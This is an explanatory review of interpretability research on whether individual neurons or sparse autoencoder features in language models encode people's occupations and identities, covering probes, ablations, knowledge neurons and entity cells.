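The features also did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates are a weak baseline because the stream has no privileged basis, and the comparison doesn't show whether features beat MLP neurons. The test also relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary with separate features for film actors, stage actors and comedians would do badly on "actor", even if each feature was accurate for its own group.

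In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, the best single feature Kantamneni and colleagues found for "actor" has an AUROC of 0.830. GPT-4o described what activates it as "names of well-known actors and film industry personalities". This is close to what people mean by an actor neuron, although "film industry personalities" also covers directors and producers, and "well-known" suggests that the feature may miss obscure actors.

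The AUROC of 0.830 is hard to compare with the F1 scores for neurons, because the same AUROC can correspond to very different F1 scores. If the feature is either on or off and one person in six is an actor, it could fire on 68% of the actors and 2% of the others, for an F1 of 0.76, or on 96% of the actors and 30% of the others, for an F1 of 0.55. Both have an AUROC of 0.83, but most of the people the feature fires on are actors only in the first case.

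For "basketball player", the best single feature scored 0.943, and its description mentions basketball teams and sports terms as well as players. A sparse dictionary seems to contain the same kind of topic unit that Gurnee and colleagues found among the neurons of the Pythia models. The task gave names without any surrounding text, so the feature must respond to the players' names themselves.

### The word "journalist" and people who are journalists

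The website Neuronpedia catalogues learned features with short descriptions, so it is easy to search for an occupation. One feature listed for Gemma-2-2B is described as "journalist". It belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation of MLP layers. The feature is in the model's first layer, before most of the processing that could identify whom a name refers to, so it probably responds to the word "journalist" rather than to people such as Bob Woodward.

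A few inputs would distinguish the main possibilities. Idealised features would respond like this:

| The feature responds to | "a journalist" | "un journaliste" | "Bob Woodward" | "the newsroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the English word | high | low | low | low |
| the profession in any language | high | high | low | low |
| people with the profession | low | low | high | low |
| the topic | high | high | high | high |

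Only a feature that responds to names can show that the model connects an individual with an occupation. Other occupation features would still help the model predict text. For example, a feature for the word "journalist" could help it continue "She worked as a journalist for" with the name of a newspaper, even if the model stored no information about real journalists.

A feature that seems to detect a meaning may respond mainly to the words used to express it. One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues tested detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the test passages into French. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A supposed "journalist" feature could have the same limitation, and a test on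 English text alone wouldn't reveal it.

Descriptions can also be wrong. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the catalogue for a researcher feature could pick this one by mistake. A subtler problem is a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" scores high on a common measure, because it covers every case in which the feature fires and the measure gives little weight to the many cases in which the feature doesn't fire. "Actors" could be too broad in the same way for a feature that fires only on the stars of recent films.

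Occupations also appear in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's page for one autoencoder, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists *Bias in Bios* among the datasets for a test called spurious correlation removal. In this kind of test, a classifier first learns to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, so it may rely on gender. The evaluators then switch off some of the autoencoder's features, here between 2 and 500, and check whether the classifier now relies on profession. A good result shows that the features separate gender from profession reasonably well, but it doesn't require one feature per profession or any stored knowledge of the people described.

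### Circuits made of neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers believed that neurons were too mixed to be useful units. Arora and colleagues challenged this belief in 2026 by comparing the sizes of circuits built from neurons and from features. A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task.

Their main task was Llama 3.1 8B's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they leave its components alone and set all the others to their average activation over the dataset, which gives m(C). Write m(M) for the intact model and m(∅) for the model with every component set to its average. Then

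faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's components set to their averages and all the others left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because keeping only the circuit intact gives the same m as the intact model. It has a completeness of 0, because averaging only the circuit gives the same m as averaging everything. If m is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

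The researchers rank components by their estimated contribution to m and add them in that order until the circuit is good enough. With a standard estimation method, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With a newer method called RelP, the difference disappeared, and a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on both measures. They say earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the output of the MLP layer, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons.

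This weakens the case for assuming that occupations must be easier to find in learned features than in neurons, but it isn't evidence for an occupation neuron. "Sparse" here means that a few neurons are enough for a behaviour, and each of those 200 neurons could still respond to several unrelated things. Neurons in a circuit can also produce a behaviour together even if none of them would make a good probe alone.

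The task would also hide an occupation neuron if there was one. Arora and colleagues estimate a neuron's contribution by comparing two versions of a sentence:

contribution ≈ (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × (effect of a small change in activation on m)

The two versions differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In one pair, they begin "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". A neuron that responds equally to "athlete" and "athletes" has a difference of zero, so the search would rank it last. To look for neurons that distinguish athletes from politicians, one would have to change the person instead, for example from "Serena Williams works as" to "Angela Merkel works as", and then check whether the neurons with the largest differences respond the same way to other athletes.

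## What happens when such neurons are altered

A single-neuron probe can show that a neuron's activation predicts a person's occupation, but not that the model uses the neuron. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the model's output. The most common change is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or another fixed value.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the neurons that their probes had linked to facts about people. They gave the models a few solved examples, then had them classify people by gender, occupation, and whether they were alive. Ablating individual neurons had "very limited effect" on the answers. The researchers list this as a negative result and give no figures.

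Ablation had a clearer effect on other neurons in the same study. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation of a neuron that responds to French text, the smallest Pythia model's loss (average prediction error) rose by 8% on French text and hardly at all on other languages. But in the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Removing a single neuron from a large model may therefore make little difference even when that neuron has a real function.

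### Computed earlier or duplicated

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the negative result. Earlier layers may already have computed the occupation, so the neuron only responds to information that later layers can read directly from the residual stream. Alternatively, several neurons may perform the same function, so the model does not depend on any one of them.

Ablating the neurons in larger and larger groups would help separate these explanations. Suppose a model has to choose between "athlete" and "politician" for Serena Williams, and its score for "athlete" is higher by m = 5. Its probability for "athlete" is then 1 / (1 + e^−m), or 0.993. If ten duplicate neurons each contribute 0.5 to m, the probability falls as more of them are ablated. If earlier layers have already settled the matter, and nothing later depends on the ten neurons, it stays the same:

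| Neurons ablated | Ten neurons share the job | Earlier layers did the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.993 |

The two cases look almost the same after one ablation, and a test that counts only right and wrong answers would show no difference between them. Measuring m, or the probability, is therefore better than measuring accuracy.

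Finding all ten neurons would be hard because a sparse probe tends to leave out duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues say that finding them requires iterative pruning, in which researchers repeatedly remove the best neuron and search again. Duplicates may also be in other layers. Removing enough neurons damages any model, so researchers would also need to ablate random groups of the same size and ask unrelated questions, such as where each person was born.

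If ablating the whole group changed nothing, the next step would be to ablate neurons in earlier layers until the supposed athlete neuron stopped responding to athletes' names. If the model's answers about occupation became wrong at the same point, that would support the explanation that earlier layers compute a person's occupation.

### Neurons chosen for their effect

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) selected neurons by their effect on the model's answer, whereas probes select neurons by their activation. The researchers gave BERT, which predicts missing words, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined the neurons at the blank. Probes for occupations instead examine neurons at the person's surname.

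Let P(t) be the probability of the correct answer when a neuron's activation is t, let P′ be the rate at which this probability changes with t, and let a be the neuron's normal activation. The neuron's attribution score is

attribution = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

This raises the activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Because only one neuron varies, the integral simplifies to

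attribution = P(a) − P(0)

The score is the drop in the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the neuron scores 0.15. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps to approximate the integral that defines the score.

Some high-scoring neurons may respond to a sentence's wording or grammar. To filter these out, the researchers wrote each fact in about nine ways and kept only the neurons that scored well on most versions, which they called knowledge neurons. They found an average of 4.13 per fact across 27,738 facts. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, while pairs with different relations shared almost none.

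Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead zeroed neurons chosen for their high activations, the probability fell by only 1.5%. A neuron can therefore be very active on a prompt and contribute almost nothing to the answer, which may also be true of the occupation neurons. However, the method itself partly produces this contrast, because the attribution score favours neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Choosing neurons by high activation is also cruder than using a probe, because many of the same neurons are highly active on every fact.

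A more independent test used text from the web. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mention both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin (with the answer hidden), and 0.019 on texts retrieved for the first part alone. For example, the neurons for the footballer Cao Yunding's birth in Shanghai averaged 3.58 on a sentence that says he was born there, but −0.31 on a phrase that calls him a midfielder for Shanghai Shenhua. These neurons affect what BERT predicts about a footballer, but they would probably make poor probes for "athlete".

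In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dispute that such neurons store knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". It picked out one BERT neuron for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of the words. The method therefore finds neurons that affect a prediction, whether or not the prediction is about a fact.

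Niu and colleagues also found that altering knowledge neurons shifts probabilities but rarely changes which answer the model prefers. A 29% drop, for example, would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which is often still the highest. These small shifts are a more serious problem than the grammar result for anyone who wants to change what a model says about a person. The grammar result leaves open that some neurons matter for facts, but the small shifts suggest that the few neurons the method selects are only part of what produces the answer.

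"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" also proposes testing alterations with synonyms. A model that has learned that dentists treat toothache should also say that they treat tooth pain, and an edit to one statement should carry over to the other. Edits by ROME, a method that rewrites MLP weights, failed this test. A similar test for occupations could check whether ablating a neuron so that a model stops calling Messi a "footballer" also stops it from calling him a "soccer player". If it doesn't, the neuron may promote the word "footballer" rather than represent the category.

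Another problem emerged when Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the attribution method to Llama-2-7B. They used multiple-choice questions and measured

ratio = average change in probability on related questions / average change on unrelated questions

A ratio of 1 means that altering the neurons affects unrelated questions as much as related ones. For questions from six school subjects, the adapted knowledge neurons had a ratio of 1.0, whether the researchers boosted or suppressed them. The ratios were higher for questions about facts in different languages, at 6.7 for boosting and 1.8 for suppressing.

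A likely reason for the poor result is that some neurons help produce an answer to any multiple-choice question, for example by promoting the letter "A". To reduce their influence, Chen and colleagues multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

log(number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1))

For 552 questions, this factor is about 4.5 for a neuron selected for five of them and almost zero for one selected for all. Removing the most common neurons entirely also raised the ratios for school subjects to 4.4 and 5.6. An ablation of supposed athlete neurons needs the same comparison, because a neuron that helps the model answer any question about a person could otherwise seem specific to athletes.

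### Thousands of neurons for one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, ablated neurons in groups of up to 50,000. Their experiment resembles the test for duplicates, but they were looking for neurons that respond to a relation. They studied 12 relations in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, including a person's occupation and an athlete's sport and position.

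For each relation, the researchers took prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's activation over a prompt and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well this average distinguishes the two groups. In effect, they used each neuron as a probe for the relation that a prompt asks about. They then set the 3,000 best neurons to zero at once and tested the model on 50 facts not used in the search.

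Their definition of a neuron is broader than usual. It covers each of the two weighted sums that Llama multiplies together and each coordinate of the MLP layer's output. Llama-2-7B has 835,584 neurons by this definition, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of them.

Ablating the 3,000 neurons clearly reduced accuracy for most relations, while ablating 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test facts were about people and things that weren't used in the search for these neurons, so the effect isn't limited to the examples used to find them.

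Accuracy on occupation questions was unusually resistant to ablation. Ablating only 50 neurons lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of occupation questions correctly after the researchers ablated 50,000 neurons, or 6% of the total. In Llama-2-13B, accuracy on occupations levelled off as they ablated more neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with few possible answers may depend on fewer neurons, and that the models may have memorised people's occupations especially well. Guessing could also play a part, because if many of the people tested were actors, a damaged model that always answered "actor" would still get some of them right.

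The researchers also tested whether the effects of ablation accumulate. They took the questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly with 1,000 neurons ablated but not with 3,000, and ablated only the additional 2,000:

| Relation | Questions | Wrong with only the additional 2,000 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 8 | 1 |
| Sport | 8 | 0 |
| Position in a sport | 20 | 11 |
| All 12 relations | 103 | 25 |

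For about three quarters of the questions, then, ablating either the first 1,000 neurons or the next 2,000 left the model's answer unchanged, but ablating both groups changed it. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if ablating each neuron did a little damage and the answer changed only once enough damage had built up. In the version of their paper published later that year, Liu and colleagues conclude that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

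The ablated occupation neurons respond to questions about a person's occupation, not to athletes or politicians. Ablating them shows how the model handles the question, but the model might represent the answer elsewhere.

In both models, ablating the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but ablating the neurons for position didn't have the same effect on accuracy for sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before the position. In Llama-2-7B, the 3,000 neurons for position and the 3,000 for occupation had 297 in common, while two random groups of that size would share about 11.

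Fame may also affect the results. Facts that the models still recalled after 3,000 neurons were ablated generally appeared in more documents than facts they no longer recalled. The difference was statistically significant for Llama-2-13B (p = 0.03) but not for Llama-2-7B (p = 0.11). Llama 2's training data isn't public, so the researchers counted documents in a different collection. If the pattern holds for occupations, ablating neurons would affect answers about obscure athletes before answers about famous ones such as Messi.

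Liu and colleagues came closer to testing entity categories by repeating the search for 11 classes of subject, including people, presidents, superheroes and Pokémon. They used prompts such as "Lincoln has a", with the same phrases in the positive and negative examples, so that the examples differed in subject but not in relation. Ablating the top 3,000 neurons caused a large drop in accuracy for Pokémon and superheroes. In the 13B model, ablation made little difference for people and improved accuracy on questions about presidents.

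Those questions about presidents all asked for dates. A neuron that helps the model recognise Lincoln as a president may not help it recall the year he was born, so ablating that neuron should affect questions about his office more than questions about his birth year. The researchers mention this possibility. Information about presidents may also be spread over far more than 3,000 neurons.

### A neuron for Barack Obama

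The clearest effects of altering single neurons come from Yona and colleagues, who in 2026 found the Obama neuron and others like it, which they call "entity cells". To find them, they first standardised each neuron's activation a, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a score for its responses to prompts about one entity:

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

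A neuron with an average z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. With a standard deviation of 5, it would score 20, because its activation depends too much on what the prompt asks about the entity. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell.

The 200 popular entities consisted of 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. In Qwen2.5-7B, the candidate neurons for 99% of the entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

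One study tested candidate neurons for specific entities by multiplying each neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. When the Obama neuron's activation was multiplied by −3, recall was 0.123 for facts about him and 0.996 for facts about Donald Trump, where 1 is normal. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing 131 of the 200 candidates, one at a time, substantially reduced recall of facts about the right entity without otherwise disrupting the model. This was less common for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82).

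Gurnee and colleagues set activations to zero, which removes what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the activation by −3 makes a change four times as large, because it also adds three times that amount in the opposite direction. The loss of recall after this larger change shows that the neuron can affect the model's output about Obama, but not that recall would fail if the neuron were missing.

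Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a cell could restore facts about an entity that the prompt doesn't name. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the placeholder the average internal state for all entities. Then they set the cell's activation to

m + α(v − m)

Here m is the cell's average activation over entities and v is its usual activation on the right entity's name. With α = 1, the cell has its normal value, and larger values of α exaggerate it.

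The experiment used 262 questions about the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the ablation test. When the question included the entity's name, the model had the first token of a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 questions. On these 109, replacing the name with a placeholder and activating the entity's neuron there succeeded 63.3% of the time. Using the average state alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did activating a different entity's neuron. In a comparison covering 79 entities, activating one neuron was enough for 41, and activating several added only one more.

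The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is too large to be an accident, but 63.3% is probably too high an estimate of the method's reliability. The researchers tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and reported the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. The percentage also excludes questions the model couldn't answer with the name present, as well as the 69 entities whose candidate cells failed the ablation test. All the entities are popular, so the results may not apply to minor politicians or athletes.

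Some neurons may also respond to something other than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a candidate neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, which is probably the same for both names in a pair, so these neurons could be responding partly to the word "Madrid" or "Troy", or to a place the two entities have in common.

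The results were much weaker in other model families. To pass the test in the last column, activating up to five neurons had to restore at least 30% of the normal probability of the answer and clearly do better than the controls:

| Model | Candidates that passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Of these, passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
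| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows that the neurons persist through further training, but it isn't independent evidence, because the chat version started from the same weights. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidate neurons in its early layers, but their effects were weaker. The neurons in OLMo-7B, the second-best model, were less specific, since suppressing one also reduced recall of the comparison entity's facts.

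### Why an Obama neuron isn't a politician neuron

The stability score alone can't show that a neuron is specific to Obama. It compares prompts about him with generic prompts, not with prompts about other politicians, so a neuron that responds equally to every politician could also score highly.

The list of neurons is better evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron is different for each of the eight American politicians listed: Abraham Lincoln, Al Gore, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, George W. Bush, George Washington, James Madison and Thomas Jefferson. If a politician neuron had been the most stable one for people like Obama, it would have come first for several of them. The ablation also suggests that the suppressed neuron is not a politician neuron, because suppressing one should have affected Trump as well.

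A neuron that responds only to Obama would be a poor probe for "politician". At most three of the roughly 1,000 passages about politicians in the dataset of Gurnee and colleagues can be about him, so the neuron's recall would be at most 0.003. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be at most 0.006.

The same model could still have a neuron for politicians. Yona and colleagues examined only the top neurons for each entity, and such a neuron might have ranked lower or been in a later layer. Using broader units than one neuron per person would also help a model represent many people. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, an older model with about 5 million neurons, has probably learned about more people than it has neurons.

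The two kinds of neuron could work in sequence. An early Obama neuron might help the model identify him. Later layers would then add facts about him, including his occupation, and a politician neuron would respond. Researchers could test this by suppressing the Obama neuron and recording the politician neuron's activation. If that activation fell for Obama but not for Trump, and if ablating the politician neuron did not change the answers, this would support the first explanation Gurnee and colleagues gave for their negative result.

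### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Suppressing the Obama neuron affects many facts about Obama at once. A more precise intervention would change his occupation and leave his birthplace and age alone. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that measures whether an interpretability method can find the part of a model's internal state that controls one attribute of an entity and change that attribute without changing the others.

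Suppose a model processes "Paris" with activations a₁, a₂, a₃, … and "Tokyo" with activations b₁, b₂, b₃, …. A simple intervention replaces some of Paris's activations with Tokyo's:

new activationᵢ = bᵢ if i is in the chosen set, and aᵢ otherwise

To change only the country, a method must make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Replacing every activation would also move Paris to Asia, while replacing none would leave it in France.

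In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether a city's country and continent could be changed separately. They trained a mask to choose which units to replace, using either neurons (here, individual coordinates of the model's hidden representations, not necessarily MLP neurons) or the features of four sparse autoencoders. The features generally did not do as well as the neurons, so features that people find easier to interpret are not necessarily better for changing one fact at a time.

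Neither neurons nor features came close to distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for the purpose. Write a and b for the full lists of activations for Paris and Tokyo. DAS learns perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, … of length 1 and replaces only the parts of a that lie along them:

new activations = a + (d₁ · (b − a))d₁ + (d₂ · (b − a))d₂ + …

If each direction DAS uses is a single neuron, DAS replaces the values of a chosen set of neurons. It can therefore do anything a mask on neurons can do, and it can also use mixtures of neurons. Its much better results suggest that information about a city's country lies more along such mixtures than in individual neurons.

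A version of DAS trained to change one attribute while preserving others also did best in *RAVEL*'s tests on Llama-2-7B. *RAVEL* found that some attributes are harder to separate than others, and that separation is easier in some layers. However, DAS fits its directions to the desired result, so its success shows that changing the model's state along those directions changes the answer, but not that the model normally represents countries this way.

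The same kind of test could help show what a neuron encodes when a probe has mislabelled it. The supposed hockey neuron in Pythia, for example, seems to respond to Canada. Researchers could take its activation on a Canadian hockey player, insert it while the model processes the name of a Brazilian footballer, and ask about the footballer's sport and nationality. This should raise the probability of "hockey" if the neuron encodes hockey, or of "Canadian" if it encodes Canada. They would need to measure these probabilities because one neuron may have too small an effect to change the answers.

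## What weak probe results imply about where facts are stored

Suppose researchers search every layer of a model and find no neuron that works well as a single-neuron probe for "politician". They might conclude that the model stores the fact that Angela Merkel is a politician across many neurons. Their argument would be:

1. The model knows that Merkel is a politician.
2. If one neuron held this fact, a single-neuron probe for "politician" would find it.
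3. No neuron does well as a single-neuron probe for "politician".
4. Therefore, the model stores the fact across many neurons.

A weak probe result doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may well be true and separate evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that the model stores facts in MLP neurons. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that attention heads usually extract the requested attribute of a person or thing, and that these heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters. Some of a model's information about Merkel could therefore be in its attention layers, which a probe on MLP neurons doesn't examine.

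### A fact about one person and a category of people

The weakest step is the claim that a probe for "politician" would find a neuron that held the fact about Merkel. Imagine a model with a separate early neuron for each politician. The Merkel neuron fires only on her name, and its output vector adds "politician" to the residual stream. In a later layer, another neuron fires whenever the stream contains "politician":

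| Neuron | Fires on | F1 for "politician" | Do its weights link Merkel to politics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neuron for Merkel | Merkel | at most 0.006 | yes |
| Later neuron for politicians | every politician | 1.00 | no |

The Merkel neuron has such a low F1 because it misses all the other politicians, and the same would be true of the Obama neuron. Each fact in this model is stored in a single neuron, yet a probe on the early layer would find nothing useful. The later neuron identifies politicians perfectly, but it would work just as well if the model had learned nothing about Merkel.

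A model stores facts in its weights, which stay fixed after training, while a probe uses activations, which the model computes for each input. A neuron's activation on "Merkel" depends on its own input weights and on everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the probe's score doesn't show which weights store the fact.

Some real neurons, such as the one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, may resemble the Merkel neuron. However, Yona and colleagues interpret such neurons as access points to distributed knowledge, so the Obama neuron may identify Obama without storing the fact that he is a politician.

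### Telling ignorance from distributed storage

A low score can also mean that the model never learned people's occupations. Take 1,000 politicians and 5,000 other people, and two models whose best neurons have the same F1. The first model knows the occupations of 400 of the politicians and 2,000 of the others. The second knows everyone's occupation but spreads the information over several neurons:

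| | Model that knows few people | Model that spreads information |
|---|---|---|
| The best neuron fires on | the 400 politicians it knows | all 1,000 politicians and 1,500 others |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| F1 on everyone | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| F1 on people whose occupation the model states correctly | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The last row shows how to distinguish the two explanations by testing only people whose occupation the model states correctly. If the best neuron's score rises sharply, missing information was the main problem. If the score stays low, the model has the information, but no single neuron separates the category well.

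In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the roughly 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Such a filter lets in some answers that are correct by chance. The researchers point out that a model choosing at random among three sports would get about 333 right for 1,000 athletes whose sport it hadn't learned. Suppose those 333 athletes were added to 1,000 whose sport the model had learned. A neuron that fired on every baseball player in the learned group, and on nobody else, would have a recall of only 0.75 for baseball and an F1 of 0.86. The 50% threshold is meant to reduce this problem, since a model that hasn't learned the answer will often divide its probability among several options.

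Asking for more than one fact is a stricter test. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can still guess correctly, or fail on the chosen attributes despite knowing others.

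The researchers then looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two groups. They scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

Features that respond to unknown entities had the opposite sign. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and on an invented player, Wilson Brown, while another fires on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James".

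These features also affect the model's behavior. Strongly boosting the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every test question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For occupation probes, such features could provide a second filter that doesn't rely on the model's answers. But they would show only that the model recognises a name, not that it has stored the person's job. They could also confound the probes. If the politicians in a dataset are more famous than the journalists, a neuron that responds to any familiar name will partly predict "politician".

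A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing. Ferrando and colleagues found that boosting the "unknown" feature reduces how much later attention heads attend to the entity's name, and some of these heads extract the entity's attributes. A model could therefore represent someone's occupation at the surname and still fail to use it. Keeping only the people the model answers correctly about would exclude that person, shrink the sample and probably skew it towards famous people.

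### Looking at the right token and layer

The information may also be somewhere the probe didn't look. The Google DeepMind team found that in Pythia 2.8B, an athlete's sport gradually becomes readable at the last token of the name. A linear classifier on the residual stream reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6 and levelled off at around layer 8. The first two layers mostly bring the parts of the name together. A probe that used only those layers, or only the first name, would find little even though the sport can be read from later layers at the last token.

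The last token of the name still seems to be the right place to look for an athlete's sport. When the researchers gave the model only a name instead of a question about sport, they could read the sport almost as well. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt includes a question about it.

Gurnee and colleagues probed every layer at the surname, so they probably didn't miss a strongly predictive neuron by looking in the wrong layer. But they note that sparse probes can't detect features that a model builds over several layers. If five layers each contribute a little to representing "politician", the best neuron in any one of them may predict the occupation only weakly.

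The labels could also be at fault, as when a perfect neuron for performers scores poorly on "actor".

### More people than neurons

If a model knows more people than it has neurons, it can't have a separate neuron for each person, so some neurons must be shared. This argument doesn't depend on probes. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 probably knows more people than it has neurons.

The same could be true of smaller models. The database of Laouenan and colleagues lists 2.29 million notable people, while the largest model in the occupation study has about 524,000 neurons. If that model stored facts about more than 23% of these people, some of them would have to share neurons, even if the model used no neurons for anything else.

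However, one neuron could represent several people even if each person depended on only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The rest of the model can use context to distinguish the two features, so no feature needs more than one neuron. Similarly, one neuron could respond to both Angela Merkel and a baseball player, while other neurons distinguish between them.

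A model could also represent each person with a combination of neurons. A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, enough to give every person in the database a unique pair. Merkel's pair could share one neuron with Obama's and the other with Messi's. The model would then recognise Merkel only when both neurons fire. This works best if only one of these people is present at a time, which is usually true at the last token of a name.

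The counting argument is weak for occupations. A model that represents millions of people may have to share neurons among them, but it has more than enough neurons to give each occupation its own. *Bias in Bios* covers 28 occupations, and one neuron for each would take up about 0.005% of the neurons in the largest Pythia model.

Training won't necessarily produce a neuron for an occupation, even if the model has room for one. The other features that help predict text probably outnumber the neurons, so not every feature can have its own. In very small networks, the most important features tend to get their own neurons, while rarer ones share. We would have to examine the model's neurons to find out whether "politician" is important enough to get its own.

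The limited capacity of a single neuron is a better reason to expect distributed storage. A classic result in learning theory is that a unit with N input weights and a threshold can usually fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels for at most about 2N inputs. The residual stream of Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 coordinates, so one neuron could memorise arbitrary labels for about 5,000 people. To classify 100,000 people correctly, a politician neuron would need input that already had some useful structure, such as a direction along which earlier layers had placed most politicians. Much of the knowledge would then be in the weights of those earlier layers, even if the politician neuron had an F1 of 1.

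### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* is the most direct attempt to trace this kind of knowledge through individual neurons. The Google DeepMind researchers chose athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They gave Pythia 2.8B one solved example, about golf, and then had it complete a sentence about another athlete's sport. By removing or replacing parts of the model and checking whether it still gave the right answer, they identified three stages:

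1. In layers 0 and 1, attention brings information about the first name to the last token of the surname.
2. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 turn this combined name into a representation from which the sport is readable.
3. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport from the name to the end of the sentence.

The last stage is simple, since accuracy fell only from 100% to 98% when the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout made from that head's weights. Attention from layer 2 onwards also matters little for looking up the sport, so the facts seem to be stored mostly in the MLP layers of the second stage.

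For names with one token for the first name and one for the surname, the researchers could also simplify the first stage by replacing it with the sum of two vectors, one for each part of the name. Five MLP layers that start from this sum still give the right sport for 86% of the athletes. These layers have about 50,000 neurons, enough for one per athlete if they were used for nothing else. The researchers wanted to know what the neurons do instead.

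They considered two explanations. In single-step detokenization, many neurons independently recognise combinations of names. The simplest such neuron would compute

a = max(0, [first name is Michael] + [surname is Jordan] − 1)

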